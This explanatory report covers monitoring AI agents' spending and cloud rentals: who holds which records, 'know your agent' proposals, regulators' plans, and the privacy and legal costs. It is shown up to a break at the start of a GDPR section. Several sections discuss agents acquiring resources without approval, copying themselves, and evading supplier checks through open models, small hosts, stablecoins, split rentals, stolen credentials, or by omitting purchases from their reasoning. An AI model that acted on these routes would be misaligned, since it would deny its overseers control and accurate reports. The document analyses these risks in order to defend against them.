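# Privacy and commercial costs of monitoring AI agents' spending and cloud use

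## How AI agents pay for things and rent computers, and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods or running software, over many steps with little supervision. It acts for a user, who may be a person or a firm, and relies on the company that runs its AI model, a payment service, and a cloud company that rents out computers. Each of these providers keeps some record of what the agent does. Monitoring an agent's spending and cloud use means examining those records, or creating fuller ones, to find payments that the user never approved or that the law forbids. The same records also describe the user's purchases, work and habits.

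How much an AI agent's payment and cloud records disclose depends on whether they contain metadata or content. Metadata is who paid whom, when and how much. Content is what the user bought, asked or computed. A bank may know that a customer spent $180 with a ticket seller at 9 p.m. but not which band the tickets were for.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Agents that spend money reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily, and shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. These figures come from Meta's chief executive, speaking to financial analysts, and people who set up an agent don't necessarily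 rely on it. Still, Meta had to ask Stripe, the company that processes Muse's payments, to raise credit limits in the first week.

OpenAI's equivalent is Dots, a set of agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user lets them access. OpenAI released them in September to subscribers on a $100 monthly plan and extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They also became available that day in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. That figure counts potential Dots customers and doesn't show how many people have one.

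### A concert ticket by card

Suppose a user asks a dot to find two seats for a Saturday concert for under $200. The request goes first to OpenAI, which learns more than any company involved later: the wording of the request, the calendar the agent checked, and perhaps the emails from the friend who is coming. Meta's agent, Muse, also gathers this kind of material in one place. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) that houses both the agent and the user's data, as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

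The agent then opens ticket sites in a browser. Each site can log the time of the visit, the network address it came from and the pages the agent opened. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now also sign in with the user's stored passwords, which identifies the user to the site. Some firms turn agents away. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon, Schwab, JPMorgan and United Airlines, which said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets.

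If the ticket seller lets the agent in, payment goes through ChatGPT Wallet, using a card the user has already added. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and has so far released it only in the United States. According to Constantin, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before the purchase and approves them with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. This approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the ticket seller handles the real card details.

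A token can also identify the agent. *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) explains that Mastercard's "agentic tokens" tie an agent uniquely to an individual user, so the network can tell the agent's purchases from those the user makes by hand. Visa has a comparable scheme. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 survey by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes agent credentials that the seller's bank and the user's bank can both check while authorising a payment.

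The rest of the sale works much like any other. The ticket seller sends the token and the amount through its own bank to the card network, which matches the token to the card and asks the user's bank for approval. The user's bank ordinarily learns the seller's name and line of business, the amount and the time, but not the event or the seats. The seller knows those, along with the name and email address to which it sends the tickets. The token protects the card number from theft, but everyone who would have seen the purchase without a token can still see it.

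Other payment arrangements change who can see a purchase. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes agents that order through a merchant's own plug-in, in which case the merchant's usual processor handles the sale. It also describes AI platforms that act as the wallet. The search company Perplexity, for instance, took the user's money and then paid the merchant in a separate transaction. The customer's bank may then see only a payment to the AI company, while the AI company can see both transactions.

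### Data and a server by stablecoin

Suppose an agent for a small crop-insurance firm needs a weather dataset and, for one night, a server to run a model of hail damage. It pays in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value fixed against a currency, usually the dollar. The tokens move on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read.

For the data the agent uses x402, a scheme from the crypto exchange Coinbase that puts payment inside an ordinary web request. Web servers answer requests with numbered status codes, of which 404, "Not Found", is the most familiar. Code 402, "Payment Required", had long lain dormant. Under x402 it works like this:

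1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price, the tokens it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that transfer, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that handles settlement for the seller, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
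5. The server releases the data.

The buyer needs no account, session or API key (a password for programs), according to Cloudflare's developer guide *x402*. The seller may therefore never learn the buyer's name, but it does see the wallet address, the network address the request came from and which data the agent requested.

The facilitator also learns much of this. Stantchev (2026) notes in *Hardening x402* that each payment carries three readable text fields: the web address of the purchase, a description of it and a reason for buying. A web address can contain a customer's email, and a reason can name the person the agent works for. Developers treat these fields as metadata, but they reveal what the agent bought, so they are effectively content. Stantchev adds that neither the seller nor the facilitator typically has a data-protection contract with the agent's operator. The paper tests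 a filter for personal details on 2,000 invented payment requests, so it does not measure how often real requests leak them.

The blockchain holds less information about each payment, but anyone can read it. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs, and could read the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the facilitator that relayed the transfer. The ledger does not record who controls a wallet or the web exchange behind a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that an x402 payment is indistinguishable from any other authorised transfer of USDC, the dollar stablecoin that the scheme mostly uses. An observer can still guess what a payment was for. Ling and colleagues traced 25,163 Base services listed in a public catalogue to 811 receiving addresses. Anyone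 who repeats the exercise can see that a given wallet has been paying, for example, a seller of weather data.

If a company runs an agent's wallet, it may be the only party that knows who owns the wallet. These companies often fund many customers' agents from a single pool, so an outsider sees one source of funds and many payers, while the company knows each customer. A user who runs a wallet without such a company has nobody to vouch for them or report on them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts this with conventional finance, where a new party must first pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify its identity, and screening for money laundering.

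Even the public ledger may come to hold less detail. Circle, which issues USDC, offers a version of x402 in which it collects many signed authorisations and settles only the net sums in bulk. The details of each payment then stay with Circle and are not recorded on the blockchain.

It is unclear how much real commerce happens this way. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base. Ling and colleagues had counted 136.7 million x402 payments there between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. They found that in 21 per cent of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within clusters of linked wallets, which may be padding or one company's internal bookkeeping. Somewhere between $188,000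 and $20.3 million reached independent parties. About 220,000 Muse purchases of average size would match the entire $44.1 million, so the card route almost certainly carries far more money at present.

A host that accepts x402 could rent out a server without requiring an account. Coinbase's documentation describes a form of pricing in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges only for what the buyer used, which would suit hourly rental. Hardly anyone used it in June 2026. Of the 259 listings that Ling and colleagues found offering it, 185 came from a single address that had never settled a payment on Base.

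Agents usually rent computers through a cloud account. The user, or an agent with the user's authority, registers a name, an email address and a means of payment. The agent then receives a key that lets it start servers and add storage or processors, which engineers call provisioning. Large cloud companies generally bill a card or send an invoice, so an agent that holds only stablecoins may have to go through a reseller. The cloud company then records the reseller as its customer and does not see the insurance firm.

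A cloud account generates a billing log and an activity log. The billing log lists each machine's type, region and running time, along with storage and outgoing data, because the company charges for them. The activity log records commands, such as starting or deleting a server, with the key used, the time and the network address. Together, the logs would show the insurer's agent renting one large machine from ten at night until six in the morning, or forty machines if it had rented that many. They would not show that the machine was modelling hail, because they don't record content, meaning the programs and files inside the machine. The cloud company runs the hardware and could access that content in many set-ups, but it doesn't need to do so to bill the customer.

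### Which records exist, and why anyone wants them

| Party | Metadata it holds | Content it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Time of each step, sites the agent visited, approvals and totals | The user's request, connected emails and calendars, the items chosen |
| Card network | Token and the card behind it, seller, amount, time, possibly which agent | Usually none |
| User's bank | Cardholder, seller, amount, time | Usually none |
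| Merchant or data seller | Card token or wallet address, network address, time | The item itself, and for a ticket the buyer's name and email |
| Stablecoin wallet company, if any | Customer, balance, every payment | Usually little |
| x402 facilitator | Both wallet addresses, amount, time | Web address, description and reason for the purchase |
| Public blockchain (open to anyone) | Both wallet addresses, amount, time, relaying facilitator | None |
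| Cloud company | Account holder, machine types, hours, commands, network addresses | Programs and files, often within technical reach |

The model company's row is empty for some agents because the company can't see what an agent does when a firm downloads the AI model and runs it on its own machines.

Banks, shops and cloud companies have kept most of the other records in the table for as long as they have traded online, since before agents existed. Agents add the model company's log of everything that led up to a purchase, the record of the user's approval, the token or credential that marks a buyer as an agent, and the text that reaches an x402 facilitator. Google's payment protocol also adds a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the user has allowed an agent to buy. No party in the table can follow both tasks from the first message to the final delivery. A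 scheme that pooled these records could do so, and it would create a new kind of record.

Fraud is the most familiar reason for monitoring agents' purchases. Card-security systems look for purchases made at odd hours, from distant places or in rapid succession, and Reiskind and colleagues acknowledge that honest agents may do all of these. Merchants want evidence that the user authorised an agent's order because, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, a bank that refunds a cardholder can often pass the loss to the merchant. Buyers have less protection when they pay with stablecoins. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues note in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that the US rules protecting consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers do not cover crypto payment systems.

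Money laundering is a further concern, because banks are legally required to look for it and have little to check when software runs a wallet with no known owner. The newest concern is that an agent might obtain money, computing power, accounts or credentials without its user's approval (unauthorised resource acquisition). In the extreme case, it might use them to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help (autonomous replication). The likelihood of this is disputed, but the copies would need servers, and someone is normally billed for those.

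Existing records serve some of these purposes better than others. Cardholders report strangers' purchases that they find on their statements, so the bank learns which payments were fraudulent. But when an agent rents a server without permission, using a card the user entrusted to it, the bank and the cloud company may be unable to tell that server from one the user wanted, because neither usually has a record of what the user permitted.

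Views on monitoring AI agents fall into roughly four camps. The first wants providers to identify every agent, through "know your agent" (KYA) checks, and to monitor what it buys. Privacy advocates object that logging an agent's activity also records its user's, and want providers to collect and share as little of this data as possible. A third camp wants to protect lawful trade by sparing honest agents and their suppliers from compliance duties that cost more than the risk warrants. The fourth prefers alternatives to monitoring, either capping what an agent can spend or using cryptography to show that a payment follows the rules without revealing the payment.

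## The case for identifying every agent and monitoring what it buys

Those who want providers to identify every agent first argue that an AI system pursuing aims nobody had given it would need money, computers and accounts. These help with almost any aim, so an agent seeking influence would probably try to get them whatever else it wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. The argument is about what would be useful to such an agent, and evidence is needed to tell whether present agents behave this way.

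An agent that copied itself would also have running costs. Suppose a server powerful enough for a large model rents for $20 an hour. One copy running day and night would cost about $14,400 a month, and ten would cost $144,000. The agent would have to earn, steal or divert that money, and find companies willing to rent to it.

Relatively few companies sell payment services and computing power on a large scale. A handful of networks carry most card payments, a few cloud companies own much of the computing power available to rent, and each stablecoin depends on the firm that issues it. An agent may visit thousands of websites in a month, but its spending would tend to pass through a much smaller set of suppliers.

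The suppliers' records are also useful because the agent doesn't write them. Developers can read an agent's reasoning or ask it what it has done, but an agent hiding a purchase could leave it out of its reasoning and its answers, while the bank would still have a record of the payment. For the same reason, auditors confirm a company's balance with its bank instead of relying on the bookkeeper's figures.

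This independence covers only what a supplier observes directly, such as amounts, times and machine hours. A customer can state a false purpose when opening a cloud account, and the reason given with an x402 payment may be only the agent's own claim.

Existing records usually name a customer, who may run many agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. If the crop-insurance firm ran a dozen agents on one key, the cloud company's log might show that the key had started forty machines, but it would not show which agent did so or whether anyone at the firm had asked for them. Advocates conclude that suppliers should know which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits, and should keep logs that let an investigator reconstruct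 what happened.

### From visibility to "know your agent"

Chan, Ezell and colleagues developed the proposal in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get it. The paper also considered how suppliers of computing power and online services could help provide visibility into agents that people run on their own machines. It discussed the risks to privacy and the power that this information would give whoever held it.

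In 2025, researchers put more weight on proving an agent's authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues proposed extending the login standards that websites already use, so that an agent would carry a credential showing which person had delegated a task to it and what that person had permitted.

Gong applied these ideas to finance in August 2026, dividing "know your agent" into five checks. The right-hand column below shows how each check would apply to the insurer's agent, using invented details.

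| Check | What a firm should establish | The crop-insurance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lasting identifier, the operator, and the legal person who stands behind the agent | Agent 7, run by the modelling team; the insurer is responsible |
| Capability | The tasks it claims to perform, its model and tools, its operating limits | Buys weather data and runs hail models |
| Authority | The wallets, accounts and keys it holds, and its spending limits | One large server a night, for up to $200 |
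| Provenance | Evidence linking an action to an instruction, a policy, a model version, a data source and a tool call | An analyst's request, the data receipt and the server log |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, revoke its authority, or dispute and repair what it did | A named manager who can cancel the key |

The case for monitoring depends heavily on Gong's distinction between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. The insurer's agent may be able to start forty machines, but the cloud company can recognise thirty-nine of them as excess only if it knows that the firm authorised one.

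The five checks also need repeating, because an agent may change its model, get new tools or start dealing with strangers. Gong would vary the scrutiny with the risk. A small payment to an approved data seller could go through automatically, while an unusual amount, a new trading partner or a change in the wallet's permissions would go to a person. A severe anomaly would suspend the agent's authority.

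Gong proposes an "evidence envelope" for each payment, which would link the mandate and budget to the seller's identity, the quote, the transaction and the delivery receipt. The firm would keep the envelope and show it to auditors or supervisors when needed. This discloses less than giving every supplier the whole record. But a supplier that sees none of it can't check a purchase against what the user allowed, so the safety argument requires firms to disclose at least the agent's limits to suppliers.

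### What an agent's credentials can establish

The standards for doing all this are uneven. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found that no single standard covers an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. Part of the difficulty is that "identity" can refer to several things:

- the trained model, which many agents may share
- the agent, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools and credentials
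- the workload, meaning one particular process running on one particular machine
- the authority that a person or firm has delegated

Engineers have made the most progress in identifying workloads, which are running programs. Systems that follow the SPIFFE standard verify certain properties of a program and then give it a short-lived certificate. A cloud company could use the certificate to confirm that a request came from the insurer's approved process. The certificate would not reveal what the process was about to do. Earlier good behaviour offers only limited reassurance, because an agent can respond differently to identical inputs.

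Delegation is harder because agents can pass work on to other agents. OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account on another, works well when a person authorises a single agent. But the insurer's agent might hire a second agent to find a server, and the second might go through a reseller. Each step should narrow the permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying the whole chain.

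Two copies of a model are identical, so a supplier can't tell them apart by examining them. This matters especially to anyone worried about autonomous replication. Otsuka and colleagues note that only a link to particular hardware would make an instance unique. Without that link, a copy that took the original's key with it would pass any check of the key alone.

Public registration doesn't solve this either. Gong reports that studies of ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system for registering agents, found many placeholder entries with no active agent. KYA currently looks better suited to tracing a payment to a responsible firm than to detecting when that firm's agent misbehaves.

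### What financial regulators are planning

Financial regulators are also addressing agent identity, mainly to establish who is responsible for a payment. The UK has published the most detailed plans. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March that it would consider whether agent payments required new rules, which Payment Expert (2026) described as a step beyond its usual practice of applying existing ones. In April, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer went further, saying in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that agentic commerce would demand a "fundamentally new approach" (Rusu, 2026).

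The FCA's Mills Review then recommended a trusted framework for agentic finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review treats such finance as a significant development for 2030 and beyond, as AI moves from assisting people to acting within boundaries they have agreed. In the October speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Rusu announced the FCA's plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, as PYMNTS reported in *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

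That framework is still a plan. For now, firms have the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from late November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed. Firms must work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation, and some products may come to need it as they develop. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

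The Treasury has also given agent payments a "high" priority. It wants standard ways to identify and verify AI agents, and clear rules on accountability and disputes, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) concluded that there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. A provider may therefore have good evidence of what a user told an agent to do without knowing the instruction's legal effect.

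The Bank of England is concerned about the financial system as a whole. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech reported by Banking Exchange that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. The Bank has also raised the need for "kill switches" to protect markets, according to Burges Salmon.

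In the United States the discussion is at an earlier stage. In June, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for an agent's payment to go wrong. The Bank Policy Institute reproduced the exchange as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Agents came up again on 2 September at the House Committee on Financial Services' *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), a general hearing on the economy. The witnesses included the heads of the New York Stock Exchange and a bankers' association.

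Heath Tarbert, the president of Circle, told the committee that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Members pressed Circle on identity controls for payments that software initiates, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Tarbert's written testimony, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* (2026), discusses stablecoins in general, but he argues there that being able to trace a payment on a public blockchain is no substitute for identifying the customer.

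By the autumn, officials in different countries were describing similar problems. On 16 November, some of them raised the questions of how to hold financial institutions accountable for the agents they deploy and how those institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) presented the statements as a sign of convergence among regulators. The same day, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

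These plans support KYA for ordinary financial reasons that hold even if no agent ever seeks power. They give less support to the wider proposal, because a rule requiring banks to verify an agent's authority would not by itself require cloud companies to ask which agent is renting their servers.

### Who profits from agent identity

Companies that sell identity checks have a commercial interest in KYA. Otsuka and colleagues describe a growing market in which Vouched sells a KYA service modelled on customer checks, and HUMAN Security sells a tool for distinguishing authorised agents from malicious bots. Strata Identity launched a product for managing agents' identities in 2025. Biometric Update carried that announcement alongside advice that investors should favour companies "securing agent-driven commerce". Regulation was among the forces expected to speed a "trillion-dollar shift". Vendors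 also use incompatible credentials, so a company could profit greatly if its format became mandatory.

Circle has a stake too. Tarbert wants supervised American issuers such as Circle, not offshore rivals, to meet the world's demand for digital dollars.

The safety argument may still be right, since it rests on what an agent would need and who could supply it. But it concerns different agents from the ones that identity products are built for. A firm buys an identity service to manage agents that it knows about and wants to control. An unauthorised copy would have no owner to enrol it, so it would approach a supplier with stolen credentials or with none. Identity checks would obstruct it only if suppliers also refused or restricted customers who couldn't identify themselves. Those restrictions would burden honest users, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous and small firms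 that can't manage the paperwork. Cryptographic credentials might spare some of them by proving that an agent has permission without naming its user.

### Agents that avoid the large suppliers

The weakest part of the case is the claim that an agent must deal with a small number of suppliers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run it without a model company or a cloud account. Small hosting firms and resellers also rent out servers, and may vet their customers less closely than the largest clouds do.

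An agent can avoid some of the financial checks by using stablecoins, because it can use a wallet without opening a bank account. Tarbert told the House committee that when a stablecoin's issuer moves offshore, the coin's transactions may stay visible, but American supervisors lose direct access to the issuer's books and responsible officers. Monitoring purchases could also miss an agent that broke into someone else's computers, since it would not need to buy anything.

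Advocates reply that incomplete monitoring can still be useful. An agent shut out of the large clouds would have to use suppliers that have less capacity and may charge more. It might also need more accounts and intermediaries, each of which could lead to its detection. If, for example, opening each account carried an independent one-in-five chance of detection, an agent that needed ten accounts would have about an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

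An agent that found one host with no checks could open all its accounts there without risk of detection. The effect of partial monitoring therefore depends on how much computing power the unmonitored suppliers can offer. One copy of a model might run unnoticed on a small host, but thousands would probably need more machines than such hosts can spare. Partial monitoring would protect less if capable models became cheaper to run, because each copy would then need less money and hardware.

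This reply is a better reason for suppliers to examine large server rentals than to log every concert ticket. Advocates of identifying every agent can answer that a large purchase is easy to split. Money launderers divide deposits to stay below reporting thresholds, and an agent could likewise spread forty servers across forty accounts. A supplier could add up the rentals only if it knew that one agent or user controlled all the accounts.

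## The privacy case: records of agents are records of their users

A cloud company that linked forty accounts to one owner could catch an agent splitting a large rental among them. It would also learn what else the owner had done through those accounts, which is what privacy advocates object to. An agent might buy a pregnancy test, a train ticket to a demonstration or an hour with a divorce lawyer for its user, so a log of its purchases can reveal the user's health, politics and relationships. If the user is a company, the log can reveal its plans.

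Critics raised the problem before many people had agents. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, said that an agent arranging a concert trip would need access to the user's browser, card, calendar and messages. She added that it would almost certainly process this data on a company's servers. In May the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Privacy for Agentic AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that a useful assistant would need as much access, and so as much trust, as an email provider or a smartphone.

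Both critics have an interest in the matter. Signal's selling point is privacy, and Schneier works for Inrupt, which is developing a wallet for agents that would keep personal data out of any one company's central store. They were also criticising the access that agents need to work, which exists with or without safety monitoring. Monitoring adds to the exposure when it gives a copy of the data to another company or an official.

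Privacy advocates also expect agents to make more and smaller purchases than people do. An agent can pay for a single newspaper article where a person might subscribe, and the payment leaves a record of which article it was. The evidence is mixed. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that the x402 scheme is meant for small, frequent payments. However, little of x402's traffic so far is clearly real trade. Muse's purchases are large on average, so a shopping agent's card record may look much like its user's.

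### Ten purchases and a diagnosis

Suppose an agent makes ten purchases in two months for a man of 58. The details are invented.

| What the agent bought | What the user's bank sees |
|---|---|
| Weighted cutlery | Kitchen shop, $34 |
| Shoes without laces | Shoe shop, $85 |
| Satin sheets | Department store, $70 |
| A grab rail for the shower | Hardware shop, $28 |
| An electric razor | Electronics shop, $60 |
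| A non-contact boxing course | Gym, $120 |
| A voice-training app | App store, $12 |
| A taxi to a neurology clinic | Taxi firm, $18 |
| A repeat prescription | Pharmacy, $15 |
| One article on treating tremor | Nothing: the agent paid 40 cents in stablecoins |

Each purchase could be explained in other ways, but together they suggest Parkinson's disease. Weighted cutlery steadies a shaking hand, satin sheets make it easier to turn over in bed, and therapists often recommend boxing drills and voice exercises to people with the disease.

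Weak clues can add up to strong evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose one user in 500 has Parkinson's, and each of ten purchases is three times as common among people with the disease as among others. If the purchases were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the probability from 0.2 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

The ten purchases aren't independent, because someone with arthritis might well buy the cutlery, the shoes and the grab rail. If they carry only as much information as five independent purchases, the probability that the buyer has the illness is about one in three. An insurer or advertiser might still act on this estimate, and for every patient it correctly identified, it would wrongly treat two other people as having the illness.

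The bank's column reveals far less than the agent's. Most of what points to the diagnosis is in the content, which the model company holds, along with whatever the user said when asking for the cutlery. The article is an exception, because its web address may name the disease and the x402 facilitator receives that address.

### How well payment records identify people

People can often be singled out in payment records even after their names are removed. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records contained no names or account numbers and gave the day but not the time of each purchase. Four of a person's purchases, picked at random and described only by shop and day, were enough to distinguish 90 per cent of people from everyone else in the data. Knowing the rough price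 as well raised the chance of a unique match by 22 per cent on average.

The researchers then made the data less precise by grouping the shops into clusters of 350, widening each date to a 15-day window and giving only approximate prices. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten singled out more than 80 per cent.

A unique match doesn't include a name, so whoever searches the data must already know some of the person's purchases, perhaps from receipts or social media posts, to identify them and learn the rest. In 2016 Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer replied in *Science* that established methods of anonymisation work, and demonstrated them on a synthetic data set. De Montjoye and his colleagues answered that the synthetic data was much simpler than real payment records, and that the methods fail on real records.

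Even if the critics were right, their methods would make agents harder to monitor, because they protect people by blurring or suppressing unusual records, such as those of an unauthorised server rental.

Public blockchains don't blur amounts or times, but they show wallet addresses instead of names. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, describes three ways to find out who is behind an address:

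- through a central service, such as an exchange, that knows its customer
- through patterns in the payments, which researchers now analyse with neural networks trained on transaction histories
- through traces that the payment leaves on the network, such as an internet address

The survey covers blockchain users in general, and agents could be easier or harder to trace. An agent that buys from the same three sellers every hour leaves a regular pattern, but an agent can also open a new wallet for each task or share a pool of funds with thousands of others. Ling and colleagues found clusters of linked wallets, which do not amount to a list of owners.

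KYA checks could supply the missing names. If a register tied each agent's wallet to a legal person, anyone with access to the register could look up that person's past payments on the public ledger. If the register leaked, everyone could do this, and nobody could delete the payments afterwards.

### New uses for old records

People's records can be used in ways they never expected, as happened with Google's Location History. Hundreds of millions of people turned on the service, which logged each phone's position about every two minutes and let users look up where they had been. Police began asking Google which phones had been near a crime, a use "unknown to most users", according to the Supreme Court opinion that law professor Daniel Solove edited for TeachPrivacy (2026). Google first gave officers location data without names, and the officers narrowed the list before asking who the people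 were.

Police could put similar questions to a company that logs agents' purchases to catch unauthorised ones. They might ask for every user whose agent bought a coach ticket to a particular protest. Solove points out that what counts as evidence depends on what legislators make a crime, and that prosecutors in states that ban abortion can seek warrants for evidence of an abortion.

Businesses would also find the log useful. Advertisers would value a list of people who had just bought weighted cutlery. Sellers could use the spending limits that agents would disclose in KYA checks. A ticket seller that knew an agent could pay up to $200 would have little reason to offer the seats for $150. Employers could study their staff. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that agents' memories, metadata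 and logs allow detailed profiles of behaviour, and gives employees as an example.

People may also change what they do because they expect someone to look. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after newspapers exposed the scale of US internet surveillance in June 2013. The study can't rule out every other cause, and reading about terrorism differs from shopping. Still, a user worried about a log of an agent's purchases might go without an HIV test or a book on leaving a violent partner.

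Other users would switch to an agent running on their own computer and pay from a wallet that no company controls. That would also weaken the monitoring, because it would no longer cover these users and they would be hard to distinguish from the agents it was meant to find.

### What American courts protect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, so it doesn't stop a bank or cloud company from examining customers' records for its own purposes. It has given bank records little protection even from the government. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank records because they give the bank the information voluntarily, as Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* recounts. Congress softened this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, in 1978 with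 a statute that generally requires federal agencies to make a formal demand for the records and notify the customer. The exceptions include banks' reports of suspected crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court began to narrow the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a week of a phone's location records. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained two hours of Location History from Google for a suspect, Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had agreed to let Google collect the data. The court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It reasoned that people who use ordinary phone services don't truly share their data in the sense of wanting a company to see it.

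The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed the decision in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (Crocker and Lynch, 2026). The law professor Matthew Tokson considers the third-party doctrine close to dead. He writes in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) that it increasingly applies only to a handful of old cases.

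But *Miller* is one of those old cases, and the court didn't overrule it. The majority repeated the view in *Carpenter* that location data is "qualitatively different" from bank records. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, openly doubted that Americans expect no privacy in what their banks hold.

How the ruling applies to agents is unsettled. Writing in TeachPrivacy, Solove identifies three situations where the third-party doctrine may no longer apply: the data forms an exhaustive record of someone's life, the person can hardly avoid producing it, or the person regards it as their own. A model company's log of requests, emails and purchases fits the first and third situations fairly well. The court likened Location History to emails, documents and calendars stored on Google's servers.

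The second test is harder to meet because most people still live without an agent. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie could easily have done without Location History. The majority refused to decide such cases app by app, which helps agent users. But it was discussing smartphones, which almost everyone has.

The bank's list of payments looks much more like the records in *Miller*. Stablecoin users may have no better protection. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in Bitcoin's public ledger or in an exchange's records of a customer's transfers. If courts keep these distinctions, police would need a warrant to learn about the cutlery from the model company, but could learn about the kitchen shop from the bank without one.

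Monitoring also invites "reverse" requests, in which officials specify a pattern and the company searches for customers who fit it. Officials might, for example, demand every account that rented more than thirty machines on a certain night. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over whether *Chatrie* covers these requests. State courts had already split on similar requests for everyone who searched for a given phrase. Colorado's supreme court required a warrant in 2023 and Pennsylvania's did not in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

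A warrant may be a modest safeguard anyway. *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026) cites research in which judges eventually approved 98 per cent of applications, after a median review of three minutes. Officials might also buy the data, though Solove says only "maybe" on whether the government can still do so after *Chatrie*.

While the case was still in the lower courts, Google gave users more reliable protection by changing how it stored Location History. According to Dorf on Law, the change essentially ended Google's ability to answer such requests.

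### What European law requires

European law restricts the company that holds the data, whether or not the police ask for it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete the data once the purpose is fulfilled. Stricter rules apply to data that reveals a person's health, political views, religion or sex life.

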